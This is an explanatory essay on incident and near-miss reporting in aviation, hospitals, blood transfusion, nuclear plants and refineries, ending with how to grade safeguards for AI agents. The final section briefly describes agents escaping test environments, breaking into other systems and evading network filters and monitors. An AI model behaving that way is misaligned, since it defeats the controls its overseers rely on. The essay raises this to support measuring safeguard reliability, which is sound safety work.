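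These numbers are easy to overrate in hindsight, because someone searching for America's most dangerous airport in 2024 might well have passed over Reagan National. Airliners carry a system that detects nearby aircraft and orders the pilots to climb or descend if a collision looks likely. Near Reagan National it issued 13.9 such orders per 10,000 flights, well below the national average of 21.7, which put the airport 114th out of 257. However, to avoid nuisance alarms, the system withholds these orders from a descending aircraft below 900 feet, and Route 4 crossed the approach to runway 33 below that height. The usual measure of collision risk therefore left out the place where the collision happened, much as the mines' list of reportable events omitted trucks.

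### Who could have put it together

The Army had the least information. It did not take part in ASIAS, and it did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes because the programme to do so had no funding. Its pilots rarely used the Army's own reporting system. It therefore didn't know that helicopters routinely flew too high on this stretch of the river. A later analysis of 523 flights there found that 260 had exceeded the altitude limit at some point. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and some of the collision-avoidance orders, but had no access to the radar counts.

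The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data. Its software flagged 874 risky encounters around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers looked at each one and classified none as a near midair collision, mainly because they were checking whether anyone had broken a rule. Radar data also showed helicopters above their altitude limits, but the FAA had not used the data to check for this. ASIAS did not actively monitor its radar counts either.

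The FAA also had no process for telling helicopter operators when one of their aircraft had set off an airliner's collision avoidance system. One operator changed its procedures when it eventually learned that it had been involved. This is only one case, but it suggests that some of the failure was easy to fix, because operators could have acted on the near misses if they had been told about them.

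Detection delay, as defined for AI incidents, was short here, because somebody able to act for the whole industry received the first reports many years before the crash. Detection delay is therefore an incomplete measure of a reporting system, since a report can arrive promptly and then go unaddressed for a decade.

### Near misses that people read as successes

Scattered data cannot fully explain why people who saw the close calls were so comfortable with them. One reason is that people tend to judge a decision by its outcome. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people judged a project that avoided failure only by luck much as they judged a success.

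Suppose a manager who is short of time skips a safety review before a spacecraft launch, and a flaw the review would have caught threatens the mission. The decision will seem right if luck saves the spacecraft and reckless if it doesn't. A report that describes how severe an event could have been may therefore get a better response than one that accurately records that nobody was hurt.

A clean record can justify taking more risk if it shows the danger is smaller than people thought. But a short clean record is weak evidence. A spacecraft design with a 40% chance of failing on each launch still has a 22% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

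The record over the Potomac was much longer than three launches, but it proved surprisingly little about the risk of a collision. The 15,214 passes took place over 39 months without a collision. If collisions happen at random, like the arrival of reports in the earlier calculation, a rate of 0.92 a year would still give a 5% chance of 39 months without one. At the usual 95% level, the record therefore rules out only rates of about one a year or more. Counting the whole period from 1986, when the FAA first published the helicopter chart, to the crash lowers the limit to about one collision every 13 years. That is still far too many, and the calculation assumes that traffic had not become denser.

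Repeated success also changed how people worked. One Army instructor told investigators about sometimes claiming to see an airliner 15 to 20 seconds before spotting it, to avoid waiting, and guessed that other pilots did the same. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that visual separation had worked so often that a controller would find it harder to notice when it was failing, especially when busy. The controller on duty was handling up to 12 aircraft at once.

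### The controllers' proposals

Some tower controllers recognized the near misses as warnings. In 2013, after a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in the area of the 2025 crash, a working group of controllers proposed moving Route 4 east, away from the runway 33 approach. Members of the group told the NTSB that they knew of no formal reply, though one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. Investigators found no documents recording the requests or any response.

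In 2022 the group proposed a more modest change, marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart so that pilots would take extra care there. It based the proposal on encounters that the FAA's software had flagged. The aircraft later collided at one of the proposed locations. The FAA's charting office turned the proposal down because hotspots were for aircraft moving on the ground and the chart's specification did not provide for them.

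By then people had reported the near misses, and local experts had sorted the reports and identified where the danger was. Collecting more reports would probably have achieved little, since they would have gone to the same organisation. The FAA's own rules also required an annual review of the helicopter chart, which should have prompted someone to look at Route 4, but the agency could produce no record of any reviews. It removed the dangerous section from the chart on 14 March 2025, six weeks after the crash.

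The NTSB has recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively, publish a database of them and promptly notify everyone involved. This would help with the analysis because outsiders could compare airports and ask difficult questions, but nobody would be obliged to answer. An existing regulation requires airlines that find a hazard to notify others who could address it, but as the NTSB describes the rule, it requires nothing beyond notification.

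By law, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to the NTSB's own recommendations within 90 days. The FAA can still refuse them, and in November 2024 it declined to require more aircraft to carry equipment that receives the positions of nearby traffic, saying the current rules were adequate. Because that refusal and the reason for it were on record, the NTSB could challenge them after the collision. If the FAA had been required to reply in writing to the controllers in 2013, it might still have kept Route 4 where it was, but a named official would have had to explain why.

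The agencies and airports that receive ASRS alerts could reasonably answer each one, because NASA's analysts issue only about 300 a year from the 126,000 reports that come in. A duty to reply still adds to the reporting burden, and extending it to every report would be absurd.

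## Hospitals: millions of low-harm reports

England's National Health Service (NHS) receives about 25 times as many safety reports as NASA, partly because it has never set a severity threshold. Its National Reporting and Learning System opened in 2003 and was the world's first national scheme of this kind, according to NHS England's *Using data to improve safety in the NHS*. Its successor, Learn from Patient Safety Events, fully replaced it in mid-2024. Both systems have invited staff to record anything unexpected that harmed a patient or could have. Recording is mostly voluntary, except for some deaths and cases of severe harm, and patients can submit records too.

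According to NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026), the system received reports of 804,069 incidents in those three months, a rate of about 3.2 million a year. Of the incidents with a harm grade, 64% caused no harm and 30% caused low harm. About 1%, or 7,737, caused severe harm or death. Among the national safety problems listed on the form, staff chose pressure ulcers, falls and self-harm most often.

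### Who reads the reports

Staff usually fill in a form on their own hospital's software, which passes the record to the national database. The median time between an incident and its record reaching the database used to be 20 days, because hospitals uploaded records by hand, but is now zero.

A national team of clinicians reviews around 32,000 records a year, according to NHS England's *Reviewing patient safety events and developing advice and guidance*, which dates from the last years of the old system. Hospitals were then submitting more than 2 million a year, so the team saw fewer than 2% of them. It mainly reviews deaths and severe harm, along with letters from coroners and "never events", which are errors the NHS considers wholly preventable, such as operating on the wrong side of the body. The team also reads everything patients and the public send in, whether or not anyone came to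 harm.

England therefore accepts reports of any severity but uses a severity threshold to decide which ones the national team routinely reads. The team normally looks at low-harm records only after something else, often a single incident, has raised a suspicion. It then searches for similar events, including near misses, and reads several thousand more records a year as a result. When a patient dies because of an unfamiliar fault, the team can use these records to find out quickly whether the same fault has occurred before. But the records give little early warning if nobody reads them until after the death. The short waits in the earlier calculation, 18 days instead of a year, assumed that somebody would read each near-miss report when it arrived.

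The severity at which the team reads a report may also be rising. The old system recorded about 1,200 deaths and cases of severe harm a month, or 14,400 a year. The new one records about 31,000 a year, nearly as many as the total number of reports the team reviews annually. Unless the team has grown, it has less time for less severe reports.

When the team finds a new risk, it can issue a National Patient Safety Alert. The problem must be more likely than not to cause at least one potentially avoidable death or disability in England within a year, according to NHS Somerset's *Management of National Patient Safety Alerts* (2023). The team issued seven alerts from 2023 to 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Accident and Emergency Departments*. That is roughly one alert per million recorded incidents, compared with one per 246 aviation reports at NASA.

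But an English alert is much more demanding than one of NASA's. NHS England's *Our National Patient Safety Alerts* warns that the hospital regulator may take action against organisations that do not comply with an alert. In December 2025, NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) gave hospitals six months to introduce training and safety checks for breathing circuits, because staff had sometimes assembled them with no route for the patient to breathe out. Another alert, listed in NHS National Services Scotland's *Check you've received our safety alerts* (2025), dealt with staff recording a penicillin allergy as an allergy to penicillamine, a different drug. The error can remain in a patient's record for years before anyone prescribes penicillin.

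The team also passes problems to manufacturers, professional bodies and specialist groups, so the number of alerts understates what the reports achieve. NHS England's *Using patient safety events data to keep patients safe* estimates that the review work saves 160 lives and £13.5 million in treatment costs a year. NHS England is assessing its own work, though, and the estimate doesn't separate the effect of low-harm reports from that of reported deaths and coroners' letters. The alert system is designed to find new risks, but most reports concern known ones, so the team will learn little about falls from another thousand reports of them.

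### How much harm staff report

To estimate a capture rate, researchers need a second count of events that does not depend on reporting. For hospitals, they can get one from patients' medical notes. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) did this for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people over 65, in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

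The investigators drew a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. A screening of records and insurance claims picked out 420 cases with signs of possible harm, and doctors who read the notes found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The investigators then asked the hospitals whether their reporting systems contained each event. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 of these, or 14%. Hospitals may have lost some records in the intervening two years, or withheld them for fear of lawsuits, so the true rate could be somewhat higher.

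Severity made little difference to whether staff reported an event. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient, so the study shows that a rule limited to serious harm can still miss most of the events it covers. With so few events, the true reporting rate for such harm could be anywhere from about 1% to 35%, too wide a range to show that staff report deaths less often than minor harm.

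Hospital administrators thought staff had not recognised most of the unreported events as reportable. Often there was no visible error, or the harm was a known side effect. Staff reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of the 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection develops over days and may look like bad luck. For a quarter of all events, administrators said staff usually did report that type of harm. They suspected staff had been too busy this time or had assumed a colleague would report it.

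The investigators counted only events that caused harm. Near misses rarely show up in medical notes, so reviewing the notes can't measure what share of near misses staff report. That share is probably even lower than the share for harmful events.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* is a follow-up study of patients who left hospital in October 2018. It attributes many of the missed events to narrow definitions of harm. Of 266 harm events, hospitals captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%, and the answers about the rest were unclear, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. The 35% is not directly comparable with the earlier 14%, because the second study also counted other forms of surveillance. Hospitals found many of the captured events by looking for them, with reviews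 of medical records flagging 54% and real-time monitoring of patients flagging 40%.

Hospitals had investigated only 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information to tell, and 11 of those investigations led to changes such as new training. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events externally, but they had reported only 5. The hospitals already knew about all 15, so better detection would not have led them to report the other 10.

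### Why a rising count can be good news

A count of reports also depends on the capture rate, so it can rise even as harm falls. Suppose a hospital raises its capture rate from 14% to 28% while reducing harm by a quarter. Its reports go up by half, and anyone who judges it by the count will think it has become more dangerous.

NHS England warns against this reading in its quarterly statistics, and the figures support the warning. In early 2026, acute hospital trusts recorded between 9 and 124 incidents per 1,000 bed days. NHS England's *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026) gives a range of 13 to 202 for the previous quarter. Care in one acute trust is unlikely to be 14 times as dangerous as in another, and a trust with 9 reports per 1,000 bed days is more likely to have a reporting problem than an exceptionally good safety record. General practice is the extreme case,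 with only 573 of England's 6,235 GP practices recording any incidents in early 2026. They recorded 1,554 in total, fewer than hospitals record in a few hours.

Changing the reporting software can also change the number of reports. NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares monthly averages from the old and new systems.

| Physical harm | Old system, January 2021 to September 2023 | New system, July to December 2024 | Change |
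|---|---|---|---|
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

The deaths recorded in the table more than doubled within a couple of years, but NHS England thinks a real increase is unlikely. Hospitals used to check the harm grade before uploading a record, whereas the new system receives records live, and staff unfamiliar with the new form may grade events less accurately. Some hospitals may also have given less priority to recording minor events. Whatever the causes, harm grades are evidently an unreliable basis for deciding which reports someone will read.

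The new system also lowered the number of no-harm incidents recorded per death from 258 to 117. Heinrich's triangle would have lost more than half its base without any change in how hospitals treat patients.

### Testing the ratio on medication errors

Serious harm from medication errors is rare, so a hospital that introduces a new safety measure may wait years to learn whether it prevents any. If the ratio of harmless to seriously harmful errors were fixed, the hospital could judge the measure by counting harmless errors. Taxis and colleagues tested for a fixed ratio in *Can the Heinrich ratio be used to predict harm from medication errors?* and, according to Yorio and Moore, found no evidence of one.

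A 2008 companion paper, *Is the Principle of a Stable Heinrich Ratio a Myth?*, combined thought experiments with data on medication errors, emergency department visits and road accidents. The proportions of minor, moderate and severe outcomes varied markedly among the medication studies. The paper also described the logic behind a fixed ratio as dubious.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 medication errors a year, and 10 of them are tenfold overdoses that cause all the serious harm. Software that blocks tenfold overdoses would eliminate the serious harm but reduce total errors by only 1%. Clearer labels might halve the other 990 errors without preventing any of the overdoses. The labels would look far better in an evaluation based on total errors. Safety measures usually target some errors more than others, so the ratio of serious harm to total errors is likely to shift just when a hospital wants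 to rely on it.

### The case for near misses, and the complaint about volume

In 2000, the doctors Paul Barach and Stephen Small made an influential case in the *British Medical Journal* for collecting reports of near misses, drawing on reporting systems outside medicine. They argued that near misses occur 3 to 300 times as often as harmful events, so analysts have far more to count. People also have less reason to hide an event that hurt nobody. And near misses show how somebody recovered from a mistake, so others can do the same.

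England's experience weakens the first argument, because a large number of reports doesn't produce reliable statistics when the share of incidents reported is unknown and changing. The argument about recovery is less affected, because one good account of how a nurse caught an overdose can be useful even if nobody knows how many similar overdoses occurred.

Critics of hospital reporting have focused on what hospitals do with the reports. Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian doctor, called the systems "frustrating" in 2008 because hospitals collected large numbers of reports with little improvement to show for it. In 2016 Carl Macrae, who had studied how airlines investigate incidents, argued that healthcare had copied aviation's collection of reports but given too little attention to investigation. Shojania didn't dismiss reporting altogether. The inspector general's 2012 report cites a later article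 of his for the view that incident reports cover a wider range of events, at lower cost, than other ways of detecting harm.

Reporting at this volume is still expensive. If a nurse takes ten minutes to write each report and a manager takes half an hour to read it, check it and reply, 3.2 million reports take about 2.1 million hours a year. That is equivalent to about 1,300 full-time staff, or some £65 million at £50,000 each. These times and salaries are assumptions, but even if they are too low by half, the system would be good value if reports really saved 160 lives a year. Low-harm reports are harder to justify this way, because they account for 94% of the graded incidents and presumably most of the work, while the national reviews that save lives mostly begin with more serious incidents. Their value depends largely on whether the hospitals that collect them learn from them.

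Staff often can't tell whether anyone has learned anything from their reports. Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australian hospitals in 2006 and found that lack of feedback was the most common barrier to reporting, with around 60% agreeing that it discouraged them. A nurse who has sent ten reports and heard nothing has good reason to spend time with a patient instead of writing another. High volume makes this worse, because managers with hundreds of reports to close have less time to answer each one. Lowering the reporting threshold can therefore reduce the share of serious events that staff report, even though the old threshold already covered those events.

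Investigating an event takes even more work than reporting it. English hospitals used to have to investigate every event that met the national definition of a serious incident, normally within 60 working days. A hospital could spend months investigating a patient's fall and reach the same conclusions as it had for the previous one. The NHS patient safety strategy of 2019 announced a replacement, the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which hospitals began adopting in 2022. Each hospital now draws up a plan for choosing the events it can learn most from, and may investigate a near miss in depth while giving a familiar type of injury a short review. It must still investigate never events and deaths that were probably due to problems in care.

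This is a sensible way to use investigators' time, because the amount of harm done is a poor guide to how much can be learned. But it also lets a hospital avoid an embarrassing subject by deciding that there is little to learn from it. NHS England says the framework may be a reason why hospitals have given less priority to recording minor events, though it isn't sure.

### Could software do the reading?

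NHS England planned to use machine learning to analyse records in Learn from Patient Safety Events. This could remove the worst bottleneck, because software can process 3.2 million reports, which is too many for the national team to read. Whether it helps depends mainly on how rare the important reports are.

Suppose one report in 10,000, or 320 a year, describes a dangerous new problem. A classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of the others would find 288 and raise about 32,000 false alarms. The national team would read about as many records as it does now, and one in 112 would describe a dangerous new problem. Using the classifier could still be much better than choosing records by harm grade, particularly if it found problems before anyone died.

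Checking what the classifier misses would be difficult, however. It would miss 32 important reports among nearly 3.2 million unflagged ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 100,000 unflagged reports to expect to find one. A hospital could instead plant reports of known problems to see whether the software flags them, but this would test it only on problems somebody had already thought of. Developers who search the logs of AI agents also have to look for a few missed problems among a very large number of unflagged records.

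### Blood transfusion: counting one kind of mistake

Another solution is to collect fewer kinds of report. Serious Hazards of Transfusion (SHOT) has collected reports about blood transfusions from across the UK since 1996. It received 141 completed questionnaires in its first year, nearly half of them about patients who had received the wrong blood component (SHOT, *Foreword*, 2026). In 2025 it received 4,046 reports, about one for every 800 that England's general system receives in a year. Near misses were the largest category, with 1,370 reports, or 34% (SHOT, 2026).

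SHOT defines a near miss narrowly, as an error that could have led to a transfusion of the wrong blood group or component if nobody had detected it (Rosa and Narayan, *Moments that matter*). It has a separate category for errors in which the patient received the right blood anyway. Specialists analyse the reports by type to see at which step the mistakes occur.

One type of near miss is "wrong blood in tube", in which a blood sample is labelled with another patient's name. The laboratory then works out the wrong blood group for the patient named on the tube, and a transfusion based on that result can kill. UK hospitals reported 890 of these near misses in 2022, according to The Biomedical Scientist. That year, five patients received red cells of an incompatible group, and two of them died. One of the five cases began with an old sample from the wrong patient.

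This near miss is a precursor in the strict sense, because every step from the wrong label to the death is known. Laboratories can therefore check at the right point, by comparing the blood group of a new sample with the patient's earlier results. A mismatch reveals the mistake. But two random people in Britain share an ABO group about 40% of the time, so many mix-ups produce no mismatch, and a new patient has no earlier result to compare. Under British guidelines, laboratories should therefore have a second sample, taken separately, before they issue blood of a new patient's own group, except in an emergency. Until then the patient can receive group O red cells, which are compatible with every ABO group.

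The check doesn't catch mistakes at later steps. The other four incompatible red-cell transfusions in 2022 happened because staff collected the wrong unit or gave it to the wrong patient. A count of mislabelled samples would have given no warning of these mistakes, even though they lead to the same kind of death. Counting near misses by type shows this gap, which a single total would hide.

SHOT has had more success in reducing some harmful reactions than in reducing mistakes. SHOT's *Key Messages and Progress Update* (2026) describes marked reductions in several once-devastating reactions, including a severe lung injury caused by antibodies in donated blood. British blood services reduced that injury largely by making plasma from men's donations, since the antibodies are most common in women who have been pregnant. This success came from reports of patients who had been harmed, because the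 reaction gives no warning that staff could report as a near miss. Avoidable errors still accounted for 83% of reports in 2025, a share that Narayan, Hughes and Poles describe as unchanged in recent years, and samples from the wrong patient remain a problem.

*Headline Data* (Narayan, Hughes and Poles, 2026) now puts the risk of death at about 1 in 40,000 blood components issued. Deaths persist from delayed transfusions and from circulatory overload, when a transfusion gives the patient more fluid than the heart can handle. Neither involves the wrong blood, so SHOT's definition of a near miss excludes both. The 1,370 near misses therefore don't include patients who waited dangerously long for blood but survived unharmed.

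## Nuclear and chemical plants: grading events by how close they came

Since 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to grade events by how likely they were to end in core damage, in which the nuclear fuel overheats and begins to melt. England's national team chooses which hospital reports to read mainly by how much harm the patient suffered, but American nuclear plants so rarely harm anyone that this method would give the NRC almost nothing to review before a meltdown. *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* (Sattison, 2004) credits the NRC with pioneering the field.

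The programme grew out of the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which had a warning much like the one before the TWA crash. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators turned off the emergency cooling too early. The reactor was at low power and they closed off the leak in time, so the core did not melt. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor urged it to send its customers new instructions, but it had not done so when a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which also used one of its reactors. The operators there made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

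### From an event report to a probability

Nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC even if nobody is hurt, including unexpected reactor shutdowns and the loss of a safety system. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), staff at Idaho National Laboratory compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power or a broken emergency generator, and drop about 85% of the reports. An NRC analyst reviews the rest. If a simple calculation can't show that the risk was negligible, the analyst enters the event into a computer model of that particular plant.

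The model starts with a problem, such as a loss of outside power, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Every safeguard depends on pumps, valves and human actions, each with an estimated failure rate. To grade an event, the analyst marks the equipment that actually failed as failed, leaves everything else at its usual failure rate and recalculates the chance of core damage.

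The calculation has two versions. If an event could have started an accident, the score is the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage given that event. If equipment was broken for a while but no such event occurred, the score is the increase in the chance of core damage over that period.

Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 25 years on average. It has two emergency generators, each of which fails 1 time in 20, and if both fail, the remaining safeguards fail 1 time in 50. One generator then turns out to have been broken for three months. The chance of losing outside power in three months is about 1%, and the chance that the other generator and the remaining safeguards would then have failed is 1/20 × 1/50, or 1 in 1,000. The chance of core damage during those months was therefore about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 2 million if both generators had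 been working. The score is the difference, about 9.5 in a million.

If a storm had cut the outside power during those three months, the score would be 1 in 1,000, even if the second generator had started. The analyst gives no credit for the successful start, because the generator had a 1 in 20 chance of failing. This protects against the habit Dillon and Tinsley found of judging a lucky escape as a success.

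The NRC calls an event a precursor if it scores at least 1 in a million, an important precursor at 1 in 10,000 and a significant precursor at 1 in 1,000. The NRC includes significant precursors in its annual reports to Congress. The threshold is higher for some unexpected shutdowns, so that routine ones do not count as precursors.

This method deals with two weaknesses of potential severity. Nobody has to choose which one or two circumstances to change, because the model varies all of them and weights each by its probability. The organisation with the most to lose also doesn't grade itself, because the plant reports the facts and the NRC calculates the score. The operator then has 30 days to comment on it.

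The model can still only score the accidents it includes. Most plant models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, so analysts estimate those risks separately. Plants also don't normally have to report the failure of one pump when others can do the same job, so an analyst may not know that two faults overlapped.

### The yearly counts

In 2024, nuclear plants sent 165 event reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). Screening removed 141, and analysts found nine precursors among the other 24. A tenth precursor, a generator that failed during a test, had no event report and came from an inspection finding. Six of the ten involved emergency diesel generators or their ventilation.

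The NRC counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, the lowest total for any ten-year period since the programme began. There was no significant trend within the decade, which the NRC takes as a sign that its oversight is working. But with so few events, if precursors occur at random, the usual statistical test would miss even a doubling of the rate over the decade about half the time. Generator failures were involved in 16 precursors in the last three years, which equals the record set from 1990 to 1992.

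Counting these events doesn't show how much they differed in risk. Two of the 74, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. Their average risk was about 67 times that of the other 72.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences*, published in June 2026, lists no power plant events for fiscal year 2025, so no event that year had a confirmed score of 1 in 1,000 or more. Future precursor counts may be harder to interpret, because a fall could mean either safer plants or fewer inspections. In March 2026 the NRC voted for a leaner inspection programme, and its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* says this and related changes reduce routine inspection hours by 38%. The review behind the vote considered the precursor record, according to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor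 Oversight Process* (2026). Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 resulted from inspection findings, but plants had filed reports on seven of those eight, so the effect of fewer inspections on the count may be small.

The NRC's list of significant precursors allows a rough test of whether the scores are realistic. If they are, their sum is the expected number of core damage accidents from those events. The 28 significant precursors from June 1973 until Three Mile Island add up to 0.9 accidents, and there was one. The 21 from then until 2002 add up to 0.11, and there were none. The match is encouraging but weak evidence, because two events, a fire at Browns Ferry in 1975 and an instrument failure at Rancho Seco in 1978, contribute 0.7 of the 0.9. With only one accident to compare against, an expected total of 0.2 or 3 would not have been very surprising either. The scores can also understate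 an event's value as a warning. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, which closely foreshadowed Three Mile Island, scored only 1 in 1,000.

### Davis-Besse: a hole in the reactor lid

The latest significant precursor on the list also happened at Davis-Besse, which has had seven of the 49 since 1973, more than any other plant. In February 2002 the plant shut down to refuel and to inspect the metal tubes, or nozzles, that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. Workers found cracks in three nozzles. The NRC's *Overview of Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* describes how one tipped over on 6 March while they were repairing it. The next day they cleared away boric acid deposits and found a large cavity beside the nozzle.

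Boric acid in the leaking reactor coolant had eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about 3/8 of an inch thick still held back the coolant there, and it was not designed to withstand the pressure. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that the lining had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. Nobody was hurt and no coolant burst out, so a threshold set at actual harm would have excluded the most serious safety problem at an American nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

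The plant had two other faults at the time. If coolant escapes, it collects in a sump at the bottom of the building, and pumps return it to the reactor. Loose paint and debris could have blocked the sump, and debris in the water would have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) assessed all three faults together over one year. The table shows its main inputs for a coolant leak followed by a blocked sump, with their product in the last column.

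| Size of leak | Usual chance in a year | Chance with the damaged lid | Chance that the sump then fails | Chance that cooling isn't recovered | Resulting chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 1 in 200,000 | 3% | 20% | 80% | 0.48% |
| Medium | 1 in 25,000 | 1.5% | 3% | 50% | 0.02% |
| Small | 1 in 2,000 | 17% | 0.3% | 40% | 0.02% |

The full model includes other paths to core damage, such as failure of the high-pressure pumps, and gives a total probability of 0.6%. By these estimates, the plant had about a one in five chance of a coolant leak that year.

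The sump and pump faults would each have scored only a few in a million on their own. They mattered much more at Davis-Besse because the damaged lid made the plant far more likely to need the sump and pumps. Grading the three problems in separate reports would have missed most of this added risk.

The 0.6% is a rough estimate. The NRC relied on experts' judgement of how fast the cavity had grown, and different assumptions about the sump gave scores from several tenths of a percent to nearly 10%. All of these are well above the threshold for a significant precursor, so the uncertainty didn't affect the grade.

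The analysis came too late to serve as a warning because the NRC finished it almost three years after workers found the cavity. The tube had probably been leaking for six to eight years before they found it. A precursor programme can't grade a fault that people see every day and think unimportant. GAO found that NRC inspectors had seen boric acid on the lid and air monitors clogged with it, but did not recognise what these signs meant or fully report them. The NRC also considered the operator a good performer, so it inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

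The NRC had estimated the risk before the shutdown. In 2001, after inspectors found cracks at another plant, it asked operators to inspect their tubes by the end of the year or explain why they could safely wait. Davis-Besse's owner asked to wait until the end of March, and they settled on mid-February. The NRC allowed this delay even though its estimate of the risk was above the level it generally accepted, and GAO's consultants found that the estimate was too low.

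### Texas City and the four tiers

Chemical plants and refineries vary more than reactors, and no US regulator has a risk model of each one. For years, many plants and refineries judged safety largely by injury rates. BP's Texas City refinery had an injury rate well below the industry average when workers restarting a unit on 23 March 2005 overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid was more than 150 feet deep when it should have been less than 10, but the level display showed a normal amount and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid and vapour erupted from a vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

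The US Chemical Safety Board later found that the same stack had released flammable material in eight earlier serious incidents. The liquid in the tower had also risen too high during most startups of the unit. The refinery had not investigated these events, and they did not affect its injury rate because nobody was hurt.

The board recommended a common set of warning indicators, and in 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association and standards body, published Recommended Practice 754. It covers losses of containment, in which material escapes from its equipment, and the failures that lead to them. It has four tiers. The quantities below are the outdoor thresholds in the 2016 edition.

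| Tier | What it covers | Flammable gas released within an hour | Most toxic gases released within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with the greatest consequences | 500 kg or more | 5 kg or more |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | 50 kg or more | 0.5 kg or more |
| 3 | Challenges to safeguards, including smaller releases | No common threshold | No common threshold |
| 4 | Weaknesses in how the plant is run | Not applicable | Not applicable |

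A release can also reach Tier 1 through its consequences, such as a death, an injury that keeps a worker off work, an official evacuation or at least $100,000 of fire damage. It reaches Tier 2 if a worker needs more than first aid or a fire does at least $2,500 of damage. Tier 3 includes cases where a process exceeds its safe limits, an emergency shutdown system has to act or an inspection finds a pipe wall too thin. Tier 4 includes overdue inspections and unfinished safety training.

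The release quantities are a crude measure of potential severity. Half a tonne of released flammable gas counts as Tier 1 whether it drifts away or explodes, and nobody has to calculate how likely an explosion was. The eight earlier releases at Texas City might well have qualified for Tier 1 or 2, and the high liquid levels would have been Tier 3.

Under the standard, companies are meant to publish Tier 1 and 2 events, which are defined the same way everywhere, and to use Tiers 3 and 4 mainly at their own sites. This is sensible because each plant sets its own safe limits. A cautious plant with tight limits will record more breaches than one with loose limits, so a public ranking would encourage plants to loosen them. But outsiders then learn least about the events that give the earliest warning. At Texas City, only the people who had ignored the high liquid levels for years could have acted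 on a Tier 3 record.

Keeping the lower tiers private also makes it hard to test whether they predict the higher ones. The standard draws its tiers as a triangle like Heinrich's and treats the lower tiers as earlier warnings. Yorio and Moore could test that idea for mines because all mines reported the same list of events. Researchers could run the same test on Tier 2 and Tier 1 releases, but a count of Tier 3 events means something different at each plant. A company could test its own sites, but most have so few Tier 1 events that this would take many years. A total of all Tier 3 events would also mix different hazards, as the construction companies' injury rates did.

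### Counting safeguards for AI

To calculate a score like the NRC's, an analyst needs a model of how accidents unfold, a list of safeguards and the rate at which each one fails. For AI, the list of safeguards is the easiest to get. A developer testing an agent should know whether it has blocked the agent's internet access, restricted the agent's passwords, set up a monitor to stop dangerous actions or required a person to approve them.

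Models of how AI accidents unfold are incomplete. An agent with internet access can break into another company's systems in a few steps, and several developers have now seen this happen. How such a break-in could lead to a disaster that kills many people is largely guesswork, and any probability assigned to it would be too.

Failure rates are the hardest to estimate. A developer can measure some of them by running an agent many times in an environment with a deliberate gap and counting how often it gets out. If it never does in 300 runs, the true rate in that situation is probably below 1%. But developers replace their models every few months, while a diesel generator may run for decades. Unlike a generator, an agent may also look for ways around the other safeguards. An agent that can evade a network filter may also be able to evade the monitor behind it, so multiplying their failure rates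 could badly understate the risk.

A simpler method is to name the outcome to be prevented and count the safeguards against it that were still working. The International Atomic Energy Agency already does something similar when it grades events at research reactors and fuel plants that released no radiation. It gives an event a higher grade when fewer safety layers remained and when the accident they were there to prevent would have been worse.

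If each safeguard fails about 1 time in 10 and they fail independently, each remaining safeguard makes the outcome ten times less likely. With three remaining, the chance is about 1 in 1,000, so counting the remaining safeguards roughly approximates the NRC's scale. But if the second and third each fail half the time once the one before has failed, the chance is about 1 in 40. Safeguards that could fail for the same reason should therefore count as one.

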